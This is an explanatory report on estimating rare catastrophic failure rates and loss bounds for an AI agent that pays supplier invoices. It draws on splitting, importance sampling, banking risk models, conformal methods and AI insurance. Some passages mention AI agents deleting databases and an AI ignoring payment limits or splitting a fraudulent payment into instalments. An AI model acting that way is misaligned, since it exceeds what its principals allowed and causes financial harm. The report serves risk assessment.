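The method assumes that future queries come from the same source as the test queries, and Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when they don't. A forecast based on this year's ten riskiest invoices can't account for the danger of a kind of invoice that first arrives next year. The longest forecasts covered volumes a thousand times the size of the test, enough to extrapolate from 2,000 test payments to the payments firm's 2,000,000 payments in ten years.

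Importance sampling can supply the probabilities that this method needs. Angell and colleagues used their estimates for 30% of the paraphrased requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But the paraphrases came from the same 309 requests, so those in the 70% were not very different from those used to make the predictions.

### Reaching a rare failure in stages

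Multilevel splitting breaks a rare failure into a chain of more common steps. If the system has to pass through m levels to reach the failure, then:

failure rate = P(level 1) × P(level 2 given level 1) × … × P(level m given level m − 1)

Testers run the system until some runs reach level 1, copy those runs, and continue the copies until some reach level 2. They repeat this until they reach the failure. At the payments firm, it might look like this:

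| Step | Runs | Runs that go wrong | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI reads yen as dollars | 20,000 | 20 | 1 in 1,000 |
| It overlooks the mismatch with the purchase order | 2,000, copied from the 20 | 20 | 1 in 100 |
| It dismisses the payment software's warning | 1,000, copied from the second 20 | 20 | 1 in 50 |

Multiplying the rates gives 1 in 5,000,000. The firm used 23,000 runs, whereas ordinary testing would need about 100 million to see 20 complete failures. But all the later runs trace back to 20 misread invoices, so the estimate is much less certain than one based on 23,000 independent runs. It also covers only failures that follow this route.

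*SCARCE* (2026) gives a similar estimate of the saving. Splitting needs roughly 100,000 samples to estimate a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, compared with 10 million for ordinary sampling. But it is hard to tell which runs are getting closer to a failure. Long conversations have no natural score for this, so *SCARCE* proposes learning one from data.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use the model's internal activity as the score. They pause a batch of half-written replies, sort them into groups by how likely they seem to end badly, and give each group about the same number of continuations. They give each reply a weight and adjust the weights so that each group's total probability stays the same. All the text comes from the original model, so the firm could regrade the same outputs if it changed its definition of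 a catastrophe.

Liu and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, however poor the grouping is. But a single unbiased estimate can still be far from the true rate. A method that returned zero 99 times out of 100, and a hundred times the true rate the other time, would also be unbiased, yet a firm that ran it once would almost certainly conclude that it was safe.

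Splitting can work even through an ordinary customer account. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used only prompts and replies to test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for prompts that trigger extremely long answers, which waste money. Their program generates random prompts, keeps those with the longest answers and makes small changes to them. It needed as few as 200 evaluations for an estimate. But the probabilities refer to artificial prompts assembled from another model's vocabulary, and the researchers warn against reading them as rates in real use. Answer length also makes it easy to see which prompts are getting closer to the failure, whereas a payment one step from a catastrophic error may look the same as any other.

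### Judging the estimates

Deciding which of these methods is best takes some care, because an estimate may be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or be exactly zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a proper scoring rule, which is one that rewards people for reporting their honest best estimate. If q is the true rate and p is the estimate, the penalty is:

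penalty = ∫ (t − q) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p

The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero, a case some earlier rules couldn't handle. The other setting, α, controls how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. An estimate ten times too low gets about the same penalty as one ten times too high at α = 1.5, and nearly five times the penalty at α = 2.

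The best estimation method can depend on whether underestimates are penalized more than overestimates. Parulekar and Liu compared methods on events with known rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Their own splitting method usually did best when both errors were penalized about equally, but an older method that tended to overestimate did better when underestimates were penalized more. A firm worried about million-dollar losses should usually prefer overestimates. The test events were very simple, each being a particular token becoming the model's top choice, and the models had only one to four layers, far fewer than any business system.

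### Estimates are not guarantees

An imprecise estimate can be good enough to reject a system. If one of these methods puts the rate of ruinous payments at 1 in 10,000, the payments firm should not use the system, because even if the estimate is 100 times too high, the true rate is still above the limit of 1 in 2,000,000. An estimate of 1 in 20 million is much weaker evidence for accepting a system, since the true rate would reach the limit if the estimate were ten times too low.

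A firm could multiply its estimate by a safety factor based on how accurate past estimates were. Tripling the estimates of Reichherzer and colleagues would have put them at or above the measured rate in at least 37 of their 41 tests (90%). Nobody knows whether the same factor would work for invoices.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives a guaranteed lower bound on the rate of harmful replies to a prompt, but no upper bound. The method treats all possible replies as a tree that branches at every token, and uses the model's internal activity to search for harmful branches. The model's token probabilities give the exact chance of each branch. The true rate must be at least the sum of these chances for the harmful branches found so far, provided the program that labels them as harmful is right.

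For one harmful request to Llama 3.2 3B, a search that generated 1,000 tokens proved that the rate of harmful replies was at least 1 in 1.7 million. Ordinary sampling with the same budget produced no harmful replies, which gave an upper bound of 4.9%. The true rate could have been anywhere between these bounds, which differ by a factor of about 80,000. The upper bound still relied on the same reasoning as the rule of three. For n clean samples, it was about 3.7 ÷ n instead of 3 ÷ n because the researchers split the 5% risk of error between the two bounds.

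A guaranteed lower bound can disprove a vendor's claim. If a vendor promised no more than one harmful reply in 10 million to that request, this search would show the promise was false. The search can't show that a system is safe, because it may have missed harmful branches of the tree. The payments firm still has to count clean trials to get a defensible upper bound.

### Why ruinous payments are harder than harmful replies

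Nearly all of this research concerns text that is harmful, long or unusual in itself. But the same $1.5 million payment may be correct for one invoice and ruinous for another, depending on the purchase order or the supplier's real bank account. This makes it hard to alter a model so that it makes such errors more often. Angell and colleagues could collect harmful replies and steer the model towards them, but ruinous payments may have no common feature to steer towards, and the firm has hardly any examples of them.

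The source of the failures matters as well. Importance sampling of outputs, as Angell and colleagues and Yang and colleagues use it, measures how often a model fails by chance on a fixed input. The firm needs the average over all its invoices:

failure rate = average of p over all invoices, where p is the chance of failure on one invoice

Two systems can both fail on 1 in 100,000 payments but need different tests. One fails at random, with the same small chance on every invoice. The other always fails on two particular invoices out of the year's 200,000 and never on the rest. If the firm runs 100 invoices 10,000 times each, it will see about ten failures from the first system. It will have only a 0.1% chance of seeing any from the second, because that is the chance that its 100 invoices include either of the two. Running every invoice once would expose both. Business failures caused by a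 strange layout or a wrong supplier record are likely to be repeatable in this way, and to find them a firm needs to test many different invoices more than it needs to repeat each one.

Rare failures are harder to estimate when agents use tools. An agent may write thousands of tokens in one episode, which makes the importance-sampling weights unstable, and testers have to simulate the suppliers who answer its emails. The payment software's replies don't distort the weights, because the software responds the same way to the same action whichever model took it. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that don't reason before answering, and leave longer interactions to future work. Yang and colleagues mention deleted databases and irreversible transactions as reasons for their research, but their experiments are on text.

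Splitting is easier to adapt because the firm can save a copy of the whole test environment at each step and restart from it. It works best for failures with clear stages, such as an error that has to get past two checks.

The idea that carries over best is creating rare conditions on purpose and then weighting by how often they occur. This is stratified sampling with a group that the firm makes itself. Suppose 1 in 10,000 invoices is a forgery. The firm would receive only 20 a year, but its staff can prepare 3,000 varied ones. If the AI rejects them all, and the trials are independent, the upper bound on its failure rate for forgeries is 1 in 1,000:

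contribution to the overall failure rate ≤ (1 ÷ 10,000) × (1 ÷ 1,000) = 1 in 10,000,000

That is a fifth of the firm's limit, and reaching the figure took 3,000 trials instead of millions. The calculation depends on the test forgeries being as good as real ones and on the firm knowing how common real ones are. If real forgeries were five times as common as assumed, they alone could use up the whole limit. The calculation also leaves out every kind of failure nobody thought to create, so the firm still needs ordinary trials on real invoices to look for those.

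### What a customer of a closed model can use

Many of these methods need information that only the model's developer has. A customer of a closed model, which runs on its developer's computers, usually sees only the text of the replies, though sometimes also the probabilities of a few likely tokens.

| Method | Access it needs | Open to a customer of a closed model? | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
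| Stratified sampling | Inputs and outputs | Yes | An estimate or an upper bound |
| Repeated sampling | Inputs and outputs | Yes | An estimate or an upper bound for the repeated cases |
| Importance sampling with an altered model | The model's parameters and token probabilities | No | An estimate |
| Following the trend back from an exaggerated model | All token probabilities from two versions of the model | No | An estimate |
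| Extrapolating from the worst cases | Token probabilities, or many repeats of each case | Yes, with repeats | An estimate |
| Multilevel splitting | A score for progress, and a way to restart runs or vary inputs | Sometimes | An estimate |
| Searching the tree of replies | Token probabilities and internal activity | No | A guaranteed lower bound |

Any customer can extrapolate from repeats, but it can be expensive. Measuring a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 on a single invoice takes tens of thousands of repeats, and the method needs ten such invoices. Jones and colleagues suggest saving money by stopping early on queries that clearly won't be among the riskiest.

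A large customer could ask the developer to estimate the failure rate. The request should name a specific error, such as paying in the wrong currency, and include a sample of the customer's own invoices, because a low rate of harmful replies is little evidence that payment errors are rare. The customer should also ask how the developer checked the estimate against direct counts of failures, and at what failure rates.

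The other option is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. The payments firm could then use every method in the table, but the results would apply only to that model. If the firm tested an open model and then bought a closed one, it would have no estimate for the system it uses.

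## Turning a failure rate into a bound on losses

Limiting how often an AI system fails catastrophically doesn't limit how much each failure costs. The payments firm counts any loss of $1 million or more as catastrophic, so overpayments of $1.2 million and $900 million each count as one catastrophic output. At the firm's limit of one such output every ten years, losses of $1.2 million would average $120,000 a year, and losses of $900 million would average $90 million a year. In both cases, the same 6 million clean trials would be enough to show that the system meets the limit.

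### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Banks and insurers describe large losses with two measures, and *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) applies both to AI. Value at risk is the annual loss that a firm will not exceed in a chosen share of years, such as 95%. Expected shortfall, also called conditional value at risk, is the average loss in the worst 5% of years.

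Suppose two AI systems each face 100 equally likely versions of next year:

| | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in 90 of the 100 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Loss in 5 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Loss in 4 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Loss in the worst 1 | $2 million | $50 million |
| Average loss | $175,000 | $655,000 |
| Value at risk, 95% | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 5% | $1.2 million | $10.8 million |

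Value at risk is the same for both systems because it doesn't measure how large losses get in the worst 5% of cases. Expected shortfall shows the difference, so it is the better measure for a firm worried about disasters.

Both measures depend on the unit, such as a year or a single payment, and on the percentage chosen. A system exactly at the payments firm's limit has a catastrophe in about 9.5% of years. If only catastrophes count as losses, its yearly value at risk is zero at the 90% level and at least $1 million at the 95% level. For a single payment, value at risk would be zero even at the 99.9999% level, because fewer than one payment in a million is catastrophic.

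### When the average loss misleads

To calculate expected shortfall, the firm has to know how large its worst losses are, and past losses can be a poor guide. In a heavy-tailed pattern, a few huge losses make up much of the total. A simple example is a power law:

chance that a loss is larger than x = (smallest loss ÷ x)ᵃ

A lower exponent, a, means a heavier tail. If a is above 1, the average loss is:

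average loss = smallest loss × a ÷ (a − 1)

Suppose the payments firm's losses start at $10,000 and a is 1.1. The true average loss is $110,000, but the largest 1% of losses, those above $658,000, account for about two thirds of that. A firm that has recorded 100 losses has a 37% chance of having seen none that large. In that case, the mean of its recorded losses would on average be about $38,000, roughly a third of the true figure, and the firm could not detect the error from its records.

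If a is 1 or less, the average is infinite. The table shows why for an exponent of exactly 1:

| Size of loss | Share of losses | Amount added to the average |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 90% | $23,000 |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 9% | $23,000 |
| $1 million to $10 million | 0.9% | $23,000 |
| $10 million to $100 million | 0.09% | $23,000 |

Each row has a tenth as many losses as the one above, but each loss is ten times larger, so every row adds the same amount and the total grows without limit. The firm's average recorded loss will tend to rise by about $23,000 each time the number of recorded losses grows tenfold.

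No firm can lose an infinite amount, so an infinite average means that the actual average depends on the largest possible loss, which the records don't show. With this power law, the average is about $56,000 if no loss can exceed $1 million and $102,000 if none can exceed $100 million.

### What banks learned from modelling their losses

Banks have tried to predict rare, expensive mistakes from their own records. Under the advanced measurement approach, an option in the international banking rules known as Basel II, a bank could use its own models to decide how much capital to hold against operational losses, such as those from fraud, processing errors and failed computer systems. A typical model estimated how many losses would occur in a year and how large each would be, then combined the two by simulation. The bank had to hold enough capital to cover its losses in 999 years out of 1,000,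 but it often had only five to ten years of its own data from which to estimate that amount.

Some researchers thought the tails were as heavy as in the table above. *Analytic Loss Distributional Approach Model for Operational Risk* (2011) argues that the size of past losses is a strong reason to consider models with an infinite mean and variance.

The payments firm would face the same difficulty. Suppose it records 50 losses above $10,000 in five years and estimates the exponent at 1.1. With so few losses, the true exponent could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.4. The yearly loss expected once in 1,000 years would then be anywhere from about $7 million to $1 billion.

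Errors in the exponent also tend to make loss estimates too high on average. An exponent of 1.1 gives a once-in-1,000-years loss of about $43 million. Lowering the exponent by 0.1 raises that loss by $57 million, while raising it by 0.1 lowers the loss by only $22 million. *Estimating Operational Risk Capital with Greater Accuracy, Precision, and Robustness* (2014) deals with this upward bias.

In 2016 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, proposed ending the use of internal models for operational risk. It argued that the models were complex and that banks' methods varied too much for anyone to compare the results. Its final standards, published in December 2017, replaced the models with a formula that uses a bank's income and, in most cases, its past losses.

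Peters, Shevchenko and Hassani (2016), in *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach*, argued against replacing banks' internal models with the proposed formula. They found the formula unstable and insensitive to risk, and warned that it could require more capital for a combined business than for its parts separately. They wanted to keep internal models and standardise how banks built them. This would have made the results easier to compare, but it would not have supplied the missing data on very large losses.

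### A maximum loss per output

The payments firm can avoid estimating the tail if it makes large losses impossible. A test then gives a limit on the average yearly loss:

average yearly loss ≤ outputs a year × upper bound on the failure rate × maximum loss per failure

For this calculation, the firm has to count smaller failures as well as catastrophes. Suppose it counts any overpayment above $1,000 and finds none in 30,000 independent trials. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 1 in 10,000, or an average of 20 failures a year among 200,000 payments. If the payment software blocks any payment above $1 million, those failures can cost at most $20 million a year on average. Lowering the limit to $10,000 per payment reduces that maximum to $200,000.

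| Clean trials | Failures a year still possible | Most they could cost at $1 million each | Most they could cost at $10,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 200 | $200 million | $2 million |
| 30,000 | 20 | $20 million | $200,000 |
| 200,000 | 3 | $3 million | $30,000 |
| 6 million | 0.1 | $100,000 | $1,000 |

Lowering the payment limit from $1 million to $10,000 reduces the possible loss as much as running 100 times as many trials would. It is also much faster, although clerks would have to handle the larger invoices.

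The formula bounds the average loss over many years, but a single year can be worse. With an average of 20 independent failures a year, about one year in 20 would have 28 or more. If one fault can spoil many payments at once, the average stays the same but the worst year could be far more expensive. A daily limit on the AI's total payments would help reduce that loss.

The maximum also has to hold whatever the AI does. The payment software has to enforce the limit, because the AI might ignore an instruction never to pay more than $10,000. The software also has to recognise split payments, or the AI could pay a fraudulent $1.5 million invoice in 150 instalments of $10,000. A payment limit doesn't prevent other kinds of loss, such as the cost of leaking suppliers' bank details, so if the AI can send emails, the firm needs a separate control for emails.

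### Small errors that add up

The calculation above leaves out overpayments of $1,000 or less. If the AI overpays by $200 on 1% of invoices, it makes 2,000 overpayments a year, at a total cost of $400,000. That is twice the most that the larger failures could cost with a $10,000 limit.

However, small errors are easy to measure. In 30,000 trials, graders would find about 300 of these overpayments, enough to estimate the yearly cost to within about 10%. The firm can then add the two figures together:

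limit on the average yearly loss ≈ $200,000 for larger failures + $440,000 for small errors = $640,000

Measuring small errors in the ordinary way and using a maximum for large ones works better than using one average for all errors, because a single very large loss can change that average completely. The firm should also check how the small errors arise, since a fraudster who finds that the AI never questions an extra $200 could add that amount to thousands of invoices.

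### Controlling tail losses without assuming their shape

Statisticians have developed methods for limiting expected shortfall without assuming that losses follow a power law or any other curve. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, apply one to harmful text. They generate several answers to each prompt and have a cheap program score them all for harmfulness. On a sample of prompts, people rate the same answers. The researchers then look for the most permissive cut-off on the program's score that meets this condition:

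estimated expected shortfall of the human ratings + allowance for chance ≤ target

The system gives only answers that score below the cut-off, and gives no response if there are none. The program's scores don't have to be accurate, but the less accurate they are, the more answers the system rejects.

The researchers tested this method on 10,000 prompts answered by Llama 2 7B, with a second program rating the answers instead of people. The method kept expected shortfall below the target for the worst half, quarter and tenth of cases. That is useful for fairly common harms, but a catastrophic payment at the firm's limit is 200,000 times rarer than a case in the worst tenth.

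For much rarer failures, the method either fails or gives very loose bounds. The main version calculates the allowance for chance from how much the observed losses vary. In a clean record, every loss is zero, so the allowance is also zero and the formula would wrongly imply that no loss is possible. Another version remains valid for small samples by assuming the maximum loss for the part of the tail that the sample can't show. With 30,000 trials, that part would be the worst 0.8% of payments, or nearly 1,600 a year, compared with the 20 allowed by the rule of three.

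These methods also assume that future cases come from the same source as the test cases. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) removes that assumption by adjusting the cut-off after every case, making it stricter after large losses and looser when losses are low. The method kept expected shortfall near the target in a test on stock and bond returns from 1991 to 2025, which included several market crashes. But it needs to know the true loss after every decision, and it controls losses only in the long run. Its guarantee includes an error allowance that shrinks over time. Even after 200,000 payments, the allowance for the worst 1% of payments would still be larger than the maximum possible loss, so the guarantee would be useless to the payments firm.

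Methods in this research often require the loss to have a maximum. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes an earlier method, Prompt Risk Control, that works for any loss with a fixed range. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) lists excess dollar cost among the losses that a related method can control if the user knows the upper limit. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) controls expected shortfall directly, but only if future cases are interchangeable with past ones and the loss moves in one direction as the cut-off rises.

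Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates how many cases a system must decline if its average loss is above the target:

share declined ≥ (average loss − target) ÷ (maximum loss − target)

Suppose the payments firm's average loss is $5 per payment, its target is 50 cents and the maximum loss is $1 million. The formula gives about 1 in 222,000, so a perfect filter would have to stop only about one payment a year, though identifying that payment is difficult.

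Kotte also tested what happens when a system moves from one dataset to another. The usual methods missed the target in 14 of the 16 cases where the average error on the new data was above it. A monitor given every true result correctly certified none of the 16. The payments firm would have the same problem if it set a cut-off using domestic invoices and then applied it to foreign ones.

### Borrowing loss data from similar work

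A firm with no record of large AI losses can borrow data from a comparable process. Perrier calls the result a "lookalike" distribution. One of Perrier's examples is a warehouse where AI-controlled robots replace older machines. The model starts with the older machines' known performance and adds a small chance, ε, of an extreme failure:

- with probability 1 − ε, the result comes from the older machines' records
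- with probability ε, it comes from a heavy-tailed distribution

Perrier then links several stages of work, such as forecasting demand, picking goods and delivering them, and simulates the whole process with and without AI. In the simulation, a failure at one stage can make failure at the next more likely. The firm replaces the borrowed figures as real data on the AI arrive.

The payments firm could take ε from its test and loss sizes from its clerks' past mistakes. After 30,000 clean trials, ε could be as high as 1 in 10,000. If the clerks' losses followed the power law with an exponent of 1, and the software blocked payments above $1 million, the average loss would be about $56,000. The AI's 20 possible failures would then cost about $1.1 million a year instead of $20 million.

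The lower figure is useful for planning, but it isn't a bound, because it assumes that the AI's mistakes are about as large as the clerks'. A clerk who mistypes one digit may overpay by a few thousand dollars, while an AI that reads yen as dollars can overpay by more than a hundred times the amount due. The heavy-tailed part of the model depends mostly on expert judgement, so the firm should run the model with several tails and see how much the answer changes.

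### Can AI reduce average errors and increase the worst losses?

In Hatmi's Cambridge essay, average errors fell 38% and worst-case quarterly losses rose 56%. Both figures come from a simulation, which the essay describes as "a stress test, not a forecast". The comparison used no real company's losses. Hatmi, a student, wrote the essay for a risk-management prize in March 2026.

The mechanism is sound. Hatmi uses a formula for how much the number of wrong decisions varies from one quarter to the next:

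variance = N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Suppose a firm makes 1,000 decisions a quarter, and AI reduces the error rate from 10% to 6.2% but raises the correlation between errors from 0.01 to 0.1. The average number of errors per quarter falls from 100 to 62. But the standard deviation rises from 31 to 77, so a quarter two standard deviations worse than average has about 215 errors instead of 163.

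The size of the effect depends on what Hatmi put into the model. The simulated company has 200 employees, and 8% of quarters are crises, a figure based on failure rates in large IT projects. In a crisis, the AI becomes less reliable just as an outside shock hits, an assumption that makes very bad quarters more likely from the start. With more skilled employees, the simulation shows average errors rising by 23%, so even the claimed improvement depends on the inputs.

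The essay cites experiments on people. In one with 1,372 participants, about 80% followed an AI's recommendation when it was wrong. In another, consultants using AI did 40% better on tasks that suited it and 19 percentage points worse on tasks that didn't. These results support the idea that people who rely on the same AI can make the same mistakes, but they don't measure a company's worst losses.

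A firm can look for this effect in its own parallel run. If the AI makes fewer errors than the clerks overall but more in its worst week than they do in theirs, its errors are probably more correlated. The payments firm would see this in ordinary overpayments long before it had any data on catastrophic ones.

### How insurers treat the risk

Insurance can also limit a firm's losses, but in 2025 and 2026 insurers were unsure how to cover AI. AI agents can fail three conditions for insurability listed in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026): insurers need to be able to estimate how often losses occur and how large they are, losses should be mostly independent, and there should be a maximum possible loss.

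Many insurers have prepared to exclude AI from their coverage. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Depending on the form, they remove cover for bodily injury, property damage, or personal and advertising injury (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). A mistaken supplier payment is usually none of these, so the exclusions would matter little to the payments firm. But similar exclusions are expected to spread to policies for professional mistakes and for directors' liability, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, has already filed a broad exclusion for both types of policy, according to Leung and colleagues.

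Insurers have adopted AI exclusions unevenly. *When AI Goes Rogue* (December 2026), by the British law firm Stewarts, found that exclusions for attacks by AI agents were not yet common in cyber insurance. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Marsh, the largest insurance broker, called AI exclusions a "backward step" and planned to advise clients to avoid insurers that impose them.

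Most cover for AI is "silent", meaning that the policy neither includes nor excludes AI. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in such policies. The estimate comes from a study by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for agents and so has an interest in showing that ordinary policies are inadequate. Still, a firm with silent cover may lose money and then have to argue about whether its policy pays.

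Some insurers sell dedicated AI cover. By early 2026 Armilla offered limits of up to $25 million, and AIUC and Munich Re offer up to $50 million. If a firm's payment software limits each loss to $1 million, $25 million would more than cover the 20 failures a year that remain possible after 30,000 clean trials. That amount would not cover a single mistake as large as Citigroup's. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Of the combinations on which insurers had taken a public position, about 53% were covered, but this figure reflects what insurers advertise, and the policies themselves may cover less.

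### The fear of simultaneous claims

Insurers worry most about many customers claiming at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will rarely get more than 20. If all the customers use the same AI model and one fault causes every loss, the insurer will have no claims in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion of claims in the other. Claims average $10 million a year in both cases, but the insurer needs far more capital in the second.

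Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers this kind of loss across many customers. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a summary of the AIUC study, argues that insurers could offer coverage limits in the billions by 2030 if they share incident data and agree on standards. It suggests that extreme losses may need catastrophe bonds or government support.

### Pricing an agent from its actions

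An insurer that charges every user of an AI model the same premium will overcharge some and undercharge others, because the same mistake costs more at a bank than in a test environment. Xu and colleagues propose setting each agent's premium from its traces, the records of its actions. Their method scores each action by factors such as whether it is reversible and how much it could affect, then combines the scores with the value of the customer's assets.

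Among simulated customers, this reduced the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569 per episode. Under a single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, so they would tend to leave and the insurer would keep the riskiest customers.

Better prices did not reduce losses, but using the traces to decide which actions to review or block did. When Xu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 real coding traces, expected shortfall in the worst 5% of episodes fell by 72%. This required reviewing 18.8% of episodes, while a panel of AI reviewers had to review 51.3% to achieve the same reduction.

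The dollar figures are less reliable than the traces. Xu and colleagues estimated losses from scenarios and 31 public cases because insurers have no settled claims. Only 41 of the 1,000 traces represented financial customers. They present the results as a way to compare policies, not as real insurance rates.

Their premium formula also shows why cover for rare disasters is expensive:

premium = average loss × (1 + markup) + λ × expected shortfall in the worst 5%

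The second part pays for the capital an insurer must hold for bad years, and λ sets how much the insurer charges for holding it. Suppose the payments firm's AI fails exactly as often as its limit allows and each catastrophe costs $1 million. The average loss is $100,000 a year, and expected shortfall in the worst 5% of years is about $1.1 million. With λ at 0.3 and no markup, the premium would be about $430,000, more than four times the average loss.

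Startups are trying to combine monitoring with insurance. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor raised $10 million to monitor every agent a customer runs, block bad actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money. Covering losses itself gives Harbor a reason to prevent them, but a customer should check that it has enough capital to pay if one fault affects all its customers on the same day.

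## Deciding whether and how far to release the system

After a year of parallel testing without a failure, the payments firm can say with 95% confidence that its AI's failure rate is below 1 in 67,000. That limit is still 30 times the rate the firm tolerates, and showing by testing alone that the AI meets the tolerated rate would take decades. The firm therefore has to decide how much weight to give other evidence, and how much work the AI can do while the evidence is incomplete.

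### Allowing for a claim that may be wrong

Suppose the firm's engineers study the AI's design and the vendor's records and conclude that the failure rate is below 1 in 2,000,000. They may be mistaken. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give a simple formula for this, where c is the confidence that the claim is right:

chance of failure on the next case ≤ c × claimed rate + (1 − c) × worst plausible rate if the claim is wrong

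If the firm is 90% confident, and thinks the rate could be as high as 1 in 10,000 if the engineers are wrong, the result is:

0.9 × (1 ÷ 2,000,000) + 0.1 × (1 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 1 in 96,000

In the paper's example, assessors are 99% confident that a system fails at most once in a billion uses, and expect no worse than 1 in 1,000 if they are wrong. The chance of an accident on the next use could then be 1 in 100,000, or 10,000 times the claimed rate. Almost all of this risk comes from the 1% chance that the assessors are wrong, so claiming an even lower failure rate would hardly reduce it.

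It helps more to have a backup claim that holds even if the main one fails, as Strigini (2025) suggested in a workshop talk, and the parallel run can supply one. If the clean year's bound of 1 in 67,000 replaces the worst case of 1 in 10,000, the result improves to about 1 in 500,000, which is four times the firm's limit. This figure is rough because the backup claim is only 95% certain.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

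A full Bayesian calculation needs a prior probability for every possible failure rate, and few people can supply one. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, point out that experts judge probabilities well mainly when they make many predictions and soon see the results, as weather forecasters do. Nobody gets that practice with catastrophic software failures.

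Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a limited belief, such as a 50% probability that a program has no fault of a given kind. The method then finds the prior that fits this belief and gives the most pessimistic prediction.

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, give the basic formula. If P is the probability that the program has no such fault, and q is its failure rate if it has one, then:

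chance of surviving m future cases = P + (1 − P) × (1 − q)ᵐ

However large m becomes, the chance never falls below P, because a program without the fault never fails in that way. After n clean trials, Bayes' theorem changes the formula to:

chance of surviving m more cases = [P + (1 − P) × (1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] ÷ [P + (1 − P) × (1 − q)ⁿ]

The assessor doesn't know q, so the method uses the value that gives the lowest answer. A very high q would have caused errors in the test, and a very low one would rarely cause errors after release, so the worst value lies in between.

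Suppose the payments firm has a small program that copies the amount and currency from an approved purchase order into each payment. Its engineers think there is a 50% chance that the program has no fault that could cause a catastrophe. It then handles a year's 200,000 payments without one. For the following year, the worst q is about 1 in 227,000, which gives:

(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.17) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.41) ≈ 83%

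The table shows how much this depends on the starting belief:

| Belief that the program has no such fault | Next three months clean | Next year clean | Next ten years clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | at least 78% | at least 48% | at least 16% |
| 50% | at least 94% | at least 83% | at least 60% |
| 90% | at least 99% | at least 97% | at least 93% |

A prior that looks pessimistic can give a much more optimistic answer. Suppose the engineers assume that, if the program has a fault, every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. A faulty program would then almost certainly have failed within days, so after a year without failures, the chance of another such year would be above 99.999%. Strigini and Povyakalo call the caution of this prior "deceptive".

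Using the worst prior also makes tests longer. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculate how many clean trials are needed to be 99% sure that the next 46 cases will be clean. With a complete uniform prior, 4,602 are needed. If the assessor gives only the probability that the failure rate falls in each of three ranges, with those probabilities taken from the same uniform prior, the number rises to between 39,000 and 47,000.

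### Why fault-freeness is hard to claim for a language model

Engineers can sometimes defend a high P for a small program because they can read every line, prove some properties mathematically and point to similar programs that ran for years without trouble. Rushby and colleagues suggest asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that passed the same checks would ever fail. Zhao argues in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-Based Systems* (2016) that perfection is possible for simple enough software, though never certain.

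Engineers have much less information about a language model. They can't read its billions of parameters as instructions, and nobody has a full specification of what it should do with every invoice. Most systems also choose words partly at random, so the AI may still have a small chance of making a catastrophic error on an invoice it has handled correctly 100 times.

Known failures weaken the case further. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) argues that, because self-driving cars have had fatal failures, assessors should assume a failure rate above zero and aim for "safe enough". The same reasoning applies to AI agents, which have already deleted databases. After a single failure, assessors can also no longer believe that a system is fault-free, which Strigini and Povyakalo regard as a strength of the method.

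An assessor can instead state confidence that the failure rate is below a small, nonzero bound. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, consider an expert who is 99% sure that a rate is below 1 in 2,000. Before any testing, the worst-case chance of failure on the next case is about 1 in 95. After 50 trials without a failure, it falls to about 1 in 1,700, but it can never fall below 1 in 2,000 because the expert stated no belief about lower rates.

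Even a strong belief, before testing, that a system is safe saves less testing than one might hope. According to Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are as safe as human drivers. If assessors began 90% sure that the cars were 100 times safer than human drivers, the cars would still need 69 million miles. Hardly anyone could justify such a belief about a new AI system.

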